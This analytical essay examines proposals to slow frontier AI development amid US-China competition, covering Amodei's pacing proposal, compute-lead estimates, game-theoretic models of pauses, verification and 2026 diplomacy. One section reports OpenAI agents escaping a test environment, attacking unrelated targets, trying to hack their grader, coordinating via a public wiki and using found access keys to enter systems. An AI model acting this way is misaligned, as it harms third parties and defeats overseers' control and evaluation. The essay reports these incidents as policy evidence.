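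Anthropic also argued for a longer lead on safety grounds. In a close race, it said, companies would release models with fewer checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It cited tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results are evidence of weak safeguards in one Chinese model, but they don't show that a close race caused the weakness.

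In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, listed seven unsupported assumptions. He noted that Amodei had predicted in early 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the date had since moved to 2028. He also rejected the claim that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, a lead of a year or two matters much less, and the long-term drawbacks of chip controls matter more.

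Ding's history applies better to factories and armies, which have to reorganise before a new technology is much use to them, than to hacking, where an attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available. He also doubted that a large American lead would be safer, citing the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that more teams can sometimes make a race less dangerous. But that finding concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. In their model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more care the further ahead it is, which supports Anthropic's position. Ding argued more convincingly that tighter chip controls would hinder cooperation with China on safety, which Anthropic also said it wanted.

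### Why Amodei called for a slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). In June he was still presenting cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies behind export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for "pacing" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed without halting it.

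On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since roughly the summer, because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models.

His second reason was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The agents escaped from a test environment, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei says they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and that some sacrificed themselves for the group. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents used a German software wiki as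 a message board, collected US census data with access keys they had found online, and entered a private Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-informed person's forecast, but the incidents themselves are documented, and Anthropic had had milder ones.

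Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
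2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, admitting evaluators. Puel calls this the first unilateral commitment of its kind by an AI company, though a modest one. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow research, so Anthropic gave up none of its lead. The slowdown would begin with the second step, when American companies would slow down together without any promise from China.

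Amodei set a limit on that slowdown, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises as a rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that he agreed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected Chinese developers to take the risks of losing control of AI that American companies were trying to avoid. He thought that if they took those risks and avoided losing control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

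The September essay therefore kept the May paper's premise that democracies must stay ahead, but treated their lead as a reserve to draw on. The essay's language about China may make the third step harder. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), an article by a freelance policy adviser in The Straits Times, argued that Beijing was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a grave danger.

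### The reply that slowing forfeits the lead

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed Amodei's proposal. Trump, however, called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that Trump sees AI as a central contest with China and light regulation as the way to win it.

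Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", as Phifer reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). He argued that "China will overlap" the United States, according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and his rule was meant to prevent the outcome Johnson feared. Johnson's objection is stronger as a doubt about whether the rule is practical, since a government that misjudges its lead could slow down too much. By the end of the month he was talking about finding a balance, according to CNA's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance* (2026).

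Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, made the most developed case against slowing. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, uses Brose's argument to distinguish AI from Cold War missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps build better AI, so Brose thinks a country that falls behind might never catch up.

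Experience so far counts against Brose, because Chinese companies have trailed for years but are still only months behind. They have kept up partly by copying, so he could be right if the leader protected its models much better or improved them much faster. But if a lost lead is permanent, China has the stronger reason for alarm today, and the risk of preventive sabotage rises.

Most of the people in this dispute have a stake in its outcome. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Limits on how fast every company develops AI could protect its position, and tighter export controls would weaken its Chinese competitors. Altman and Musk run rival companies that would benefit if Anthropic slowed down. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons. Trump and Johnson would have to defend regulation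 they had opposed. These interests are a good reason to look at the figures, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

### How large is the lead?

Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. Even within AI, a country can lead in at least three ways: model quality (what its best models can do today), research speed (how fast it improves them) and compute, which limits both its research and the number of AI systems it can run.

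Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in quality. Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber abilities. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, the writer Dan Wang gives American companies a lead of six to nine months.

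Any of these figures could be too low, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. The figures could also be too high. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies were beginning to keep their best models private, and outsiders cannot include those models in comparisons.

The American advantage in compute is larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%. The gap between leading data centers is wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

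| Kind of lead | Estimate of the American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | 3 months, against open-weight models | Raschka |
| Model quality | 6 to 9 months | Freedom Frequency |
| Research speed | 1.9 times as fast, for a leading company at equal model quality | Parrack |
| Compute | 6.4 to 1 in 2025 | RAND |
| Compute | 7 to 1 | Freedom Frequency |
| Compute | 9 to 1 | Parrack |

Under Amodei's rule, a three-month lead in model quality would leave very little time to slow down. The case for pacing is much stronger if the lead that matters is in compute.

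### Forethought's case that pacing is affordable

Avi Parrack made that case for Forethought, a research organisation, at the end of October. He assumed that pacing was good for safety and asked only whether American national security could withstand it. In his view, the United States leads by a few months in research and several years in compute, and pacing would use up only the research lead.

He starts from a ratio of nine units of compute in the United States to one in China. If each country uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI for its economy and armed forces, while China has 0.5. The American advantage in deployment is 17 to 1. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker.

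The United States would also have room to speed up again. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split every problem into parts and work on all the parts at once. Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives about twice the speed.

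The ratio of 17 to 1 depends on assumptions that are easy to vary:

| Assumption | American compute left for deployment | Chinese compute left for deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's case | 8.5 | 0.5 | 17 to 1 |
| The American advantage is 7 to 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 13 to 1 |
| Four American companies each match Chinese research | 7 | 0.5 | 14 to 1 |
| China spends only a fifth of its compute on research | 8.8 | 0.8 | 11 to 1 |
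| Chinese companies rent one of the nine American units | 7 | 1 | 7 to 1 |

The advantage remains under all these changes, though it shrinks most if China can rent or smuggle American chips. China could also pool its compute in one project while American companies compete with each other. If four American companies had 2.25 units each, each would have to use 22% of its compute to match half a unit of pooled Chinese research. That is feasible, but it is more than the "small fraction" Parrack describes. China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects in *Why America Wins* that they will remain expensive and behind the best chips in 2027 and 2028.

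Theft and copying matter more to the argument. Parrack calls the American lead in research "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights of the best models or distil them, and he doubts that American companies are on course to keep out a determined state. This supports his emphasis on compute, because a thief who copies a model doesn't get the chips to run it. The risk of theft and copying also weakens the case for sprinting, since a faster American programme gives China better models to take. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too.

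But pacing makes models more secure only if companies use the time to protect them. Having 17 times as many AI systems as China also may not make up for having worse ones, because an attacker needs only one unguarded flaw and most American compute serves private customers who have no part in national defence. If China had a model that could find flaws no American model could, the United States would be vulnerable however many more systems it had.

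Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development overall, because accidents cause delays too. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. But eleven days at one company is short compared with the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

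### Why a six-month lead could take a year to close

The United States could probably stop AI development for longer than the length of its lead before China caught up. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, explains why in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a model of two countries, a leader and a follower. Gan assumes that the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount *a* each month, and that learning from the leader closes a fixed share δ of the gap between them each month.

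If the gap is G and the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. Starting from a gap of G₀, after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u stand for δG₀/a, the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time is then

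T = ln(1 + u)/δ

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and learning from the leader closes 13.2% of the gap a month. While the leader is still advancing, the follower gains 3.4 + 13.2 = 16.6 points a month and just keeps pace. Covering 100 points at that speed takes six months, so the leader is six months ahead. If the leader stops, however, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less each month as the gap shrinks. In the formula, u is 13.2/3.4, or about 3.9, and the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/0.132, or about 12 months.

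A leader that halts stays ahead for twice as long as its lead because the follower has less left to copy as it catches up. In the first six months, the follower closes 69 points of the 100-point gap. By then, copying adds only about 4 points a month, and the last 31 points take another six months.

The 12 months are an assumption, however. Gan took the length of the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and worked backwards to calculate that the follower must get about 80% of its progress by learning from the leader. If China relies less on American work than that, it will catch up sooner. With no copying at all, a six-month lead would last six months.

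The compute estimates suggest that China relies on copying less than Gan's main case assumes. In that case, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 would give China 11% of the leader's compute, and so a third of its research speed under the square-root rule that Gan also uses. When Gan raised the follower's own research to 27% and 42% of the leader's speed, the catch-up time fell to 9.1 and 7.6 months. If the lead is six months, China is therefore more likely to catch up in eight or nine months than in twelve. If Raschka's figure of three months is right, China would catch up in about six months even with 80% copying.

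The formula also does not cover sudden theft. It treats learning as a steady flow, but a spy who stole the weights of the leader's best model could close most of the gap in a day.

### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down can keep some of its lead if it still advances faster than the follower's own research. If the leader advances at speed v and the follower's own research at speed a, the gap G changes by v − a − δG a month and settles at (v − a)/δ. If v equals a, the gap shrinks towards zero but the follower never overtakes. If v is less than a, the leader eventually loses its lead unless it reaches the end of the race first.

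This complicates Parrack's proposal. If the United States matched Chinese research, its whole lead would disappear, leaving only its advantage in deployment. He suggests that the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China to extend its lead. But twice the compute gives about 1.4 times the speed, and with the example's numbers the gap would still shrink from 100 points to about 11. For the lead to grow, the United States would also have to stop most of the copying.

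The minimum speed is still low. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates as AI improves, the leader normally uses half its compute for research but needs only 0.86% to avoid being overtaken. At 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months. If China had a ninth of American compute, the minimum would be about 5.6% by the same calculation. A leader that stays close to the minimum gradually loses nearly all its time to respond, so a small error or a stolen model could let the follower overtake it.

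### What pacing does to the modelled risk

Gan also estimates how pacing changes the chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI. In the model, danger comes both from using powerful AI and from training something more powerful. Safety research reduces both, and its benefits last. Gan then tests policies for the leader while the follower races, including several that Lifland and colleagues had proposed for American companies:

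| The leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if the other country's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% | 97% |
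| A ceiling on risk in any month | 97% | 99% |

The fall in risk from 80% to 29% comes mostly from the safety research. A pause of the same length that devotes all compute to customers leaves the risk at 71%, which supports Amodei's insistence on using the time well. The pause also uses up the entire lead, since the follower catches up just as it ends. The leader then pulls ahead again with the chips it has accumulated, but its government would have to watch China catch up and trust that its own country would regain the lead.

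The last two rules in the table make the world less safe than a race does. If Gan leaves the follower out, the ceiling cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models cuts it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader most in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, having done less safety research, and the world spends longer with two dangerous programmes. Fixed shares of compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

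These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The leader's 75% risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. If that risk were 25%, a race would carry a risk of 28%. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) finds slower growth. If the most dangerous stage of development took 36 months instead of 18, the best unilateral pause would leave a risk of 49%.

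The largest uncertainty is whether the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists could protect everyone from the other country's AI. If it could not, a 12-month American pause would lower the risk only from 99% to 94%. The risk would fall by the same amount if there were no pause but Chinese developers adopted half of America's progress in safety. Both measures together would lower it to 47%.

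## A US-Chinese AI pause: incentives, verification and time limits

If China and the United States stopped developing stronger AI at the same time, neither would lose ground to the other and both could stop for longer. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if they race. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both countries do. But a leader that pauses alone must restart after 12 months or let its rival overtake it. If both pause, they can continue, and the risk falls to 7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one.

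These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79%, because the follower still has to go through the most dangerous stage of development, and Gan assumes that it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Whether the first country can end the danger changes the result by 72 percentage points, while extending the pause from 12 to 24 months changes it by 20.

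Even 79% is better than the 99% for a race on the same assumption, so both countries would gain if both kept to a pause. But each might gain more by secretly continuing development while the other paused.

### The temptation to cheat

Gan gives each country four possible outcomes. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both race. A catastrophe eliminates both values. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

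| The country | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| advances | pauses | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| pauses | pauses | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| advances | advances | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| pauses | advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 each. Monitoring can change that if it reveals a secret programme while the other country still has time to respond. That country would then restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. As a result, the cheat would get 1.0 instead of 3.2.

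Let m be the average number of times a month that monitors would find a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing within the window is e^(−mw). A country keeps its promise if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

So e^(−mw) can be at most 1.5/2.2, which means mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The monitoring rate m must therefore be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is about 0.032 findings a month, which gives monitors only a 32% chance of catching cheating in time. That is enough because a cheating state gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

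A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Few defence ministries would accept those odds, and cutting them to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month. In Gan's example, neither country would accept that much monitoring, because a rate of m findings a month lowers each one's payoff by 27m, and a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Each will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. A deal is possible only if 0.383/w, where w is the response window in months, is no more than 0.0556, so the window must be at least 6.89 months.

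### Why growing compute ends the deal

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, which is how long Gan's catch-up formula says a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. During the pause, neither country's best model improves, but both countries' stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and needs less time to overtake the other.

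| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed costs more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race for 1.0. A government that only compared the two countries' models would get no warning, because the gap between them has not changed. A treaty that required monitors to detect cheating within a year would be adequate on the first day but too slow by month 12, when a cheat needs less than nine months to catch up.

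Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing what would make a deal last longer or fail sooner.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| A country needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
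| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research is 27% as fast as the leader's, instead of 13% | 8.0 |
| The follower's own research is 42% as fast | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

In the example, shared safety research cuts the risk during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive, and each country will pay more for monitoring. The critical window also shrinks from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

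The rows on the follower's research are less encouraging. If Chinese research runs at about a third of American speed, as Parrack's compute estimate implies, the deal would end between month 2.5 and month 8. Cheaper monitoring would matter most in that case. If monitoring cost half as much, even a follower with as much compute as the leader could join a deal, at least at first.

A treaty could also stop the growth of compute. In Gan's model, this would keep the window at 12 months, although in reality better training methods would still shorten it.

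Gan probably exaggerates the danger of being overtaken, which the game counts as a decisive loss. In the same simulation, a follower still finishes second even if it cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and the leader passes it again after restarting. If only finishing first matters, Chinese cheating would achieve little, and China would have more reason to worry about American cheating.

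Even where a deal is possible, the model doesn't guarantee one. If each country expects the other to race, both still race.

### When fear is enough

In Gan's game, monitoring makes a pause possible. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that enough fear of losing control could make one possible even without monitoring. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public supports it.

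In their model, published in May, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. A state gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if either state loses control. W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C can be far above 1, since extinction would be worse than losing a contest. σ measures how uncertain the race is. When it is low, the more capable state almost always wins.

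Let L be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ, the boost from racing against a rival that pauses. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1

It prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1

For two equally capable states, L is 0.5 and the formulas give these thresholds:

| | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
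|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. Uncertainty also lowers them, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins.

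The result changes when one state is ahead. If the leader's advantage is 0.3 and the other numbers are as in the first row, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races unless C is at least 3.9, because racing against a careful leader raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. For both to pause, the country that is behind, currently China, therefore has to be more afraid than the leader.

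Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid. They cite expert letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and it shows little about how bad Xi Jinping thinks losing control of AI would be.

In the model, a "pause" also means developing AI with full safety, and a state that pauses can still win the prize. This makes pausing more attractive than a real moratorium, during which nobody would win it. The states also choose only once, so neither can promise to stop and then cheat.

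Gan found that fear of a race can even undermine a deal to pause. With the simulation's own risks, 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month joint pause, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep pausing than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The threat would become credible only after six months of safety research had made a race safe enough to join, and the deal would then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

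### What inspectors could check

The most specific proposal for a verified pause is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers would train models only in the audited ones, and both countries would make their research transparent.

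A five-year pause is about three times as long as the longest pause that could be sustained in Gan's main example. Plan A would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or a limit on new chips, probably in combination.

Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count, because inspectors could compare factories' production records with what they find in data centres. But inspectors could miss chips that smugglers had moved before the count began, or that a country had made and never declared. Even with only a tenth of China's research chips, a secret programme would run at about a third of full speed under the square-root rule. If it could still learn from American work as quickly as before, the example figures for the catch-up formula imply that it would overtake a frozen American programme in about 20 months, instead of 12 at full speed.

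Large data centres are hard to hide, but Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, so a treaty would have to cover data centres in countries that hadn't signed it.

Training runs are the hardest to judge because developers use the same chips to serve customers, study safety and build stronger models, and a pause would forbid only the last. An auditor could check the records of a large run in a declared data centre, but would find it much harder to tell whether a series of small experiments was safety research or the beginning of a better training method. Inspectors could also miss a new method worked out on paper, or a stolen copy of a model's weights.

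Enforcing a pause takes more than finding violations. A 1989 American government assessment of START, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having a response ready in time as separate tasks. Soviet officials disputed the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years after satellites found it. A six-year dispute over a suspicious training run would last longer than every response window in Gan's example.

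Gan also leaves out false alarms and counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. Coe and Vaynman argued that weapons inspectors may learn things that would help their own side in a war. The same may apply to data centres, which hold military software and valuable models, so monitoring would have greater drawbacks than Gan assumes.

Governments may accept such inspections only after a serious accident. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an overview on the website LessWrong, begins its scenario for combining the methods after a "warning shot".

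### How a slowdown looks from China

Many Chinese commentators doubt that Americans calling for a slowdown intend to slow down themselves. Qi (2026) reported several experts' views in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, four days after Amodei's essay. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition" and called for countries to develop AI together.

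State media choose which experts to quote, so this is better evidence of Beijing's public position than of what its leaders would accept in private. The suspicion does have a basis, because Amodei asked Washington in his essay to tighten chip controls on China, and his rule for slowing down would always leave China second.

Cold War precedents may not reassure Chinese officials either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

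Gan's model supports the Chinese objection. If the leader expects 55% of control over the future instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the deal ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. If the leader expects 60%, it ends at month 2.9. China would have little reason to keep an agreement that protected a large American advantage.

### Threats and narrower bargains

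In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) accept that China will not agree to a deal that makes it permanently second. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", restricting the trade that Chinese AI depends on, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

In Gan's game, such a threat would work by making a race worse for China. If it cut China's payoff from a race from 1.0 to 0.7, China would be less tempted to cheat, because it would get only 0.7 if it were caught. The deal would then last until about month 23. But a threat that cut the payoff below the 0.6 that China gets by waiting could backfire, because China would not restart after catching the United States cheating, and nothing would deter American cheating.

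Threatening restrictions helps the United States bargain only if it will lift or withhold them in return for a deal, and it has already imposed many of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was ordering few of them while it built its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". The threat will lose its force if China learns to manage without American chips.

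In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice in Washington between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Salib's proposal needs both approaches, because strict enforcement makes the threat credible and a willingness to trade the controls away gives China a reason to agree.

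Others doubt that China would keep its word. A former State Department expert on arms control with Russia writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but has little willingness to make strong commitments and abide by them. That is a reason to insist on verification, though China could reasonably have the same doubt about an American government that rejected even informal nuclear limits in February.

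A narrower agreement would not limit how fast either country develops AI. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, argues that the United States has a security interest in cooperating on AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. Both countries would suffer if an attack by AI agents spread through software and supply chains that they both use. A company or country that reports a failure bears the burden of doing so and may reveal weaknesses to attackers, while everyone else benefits. Each will therefore report too few failures unless others report theirs too.

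This kind of cooperation is much easier to agree on, because a country that shares a warning loses little if its rival shares nothing, but it may also achieve much less. In Gan's harder case, where one country's success does not end the danger from the other, the risk from a full-speed race barely falls if China adopts half of America's safety progress. That sharing helps much more if the United States also slows down to give itself time for safety research. If it spent 7.7% of its compute on stronger models and 25% on safety, the risk would be 90% without the sharing and 35% with it.

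### What governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi have discussed AI several times this year without agreeing to slow its development. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to raise the subject in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible.

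The visit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The White House expected the next exchange by November, while Beijing expected it in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

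An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American agent escaped and attacked Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It may still spread better safety practices among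 the companies that signed, but without the two leading countries it cannot remove their fear of falling behind each other.

A week later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent compute. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after that, on the day of their joint declaration with Putin. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). A treaty to pause before superintelligence would need a definition that inspectors could apply. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would also draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

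Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI launch major military operations by itself. This goes further than the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The rule would be at least as hard to verify as the Lima promise, and governments could disagree about which operations are "major". Bessent also said that American companies must keep their lead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the agreement.

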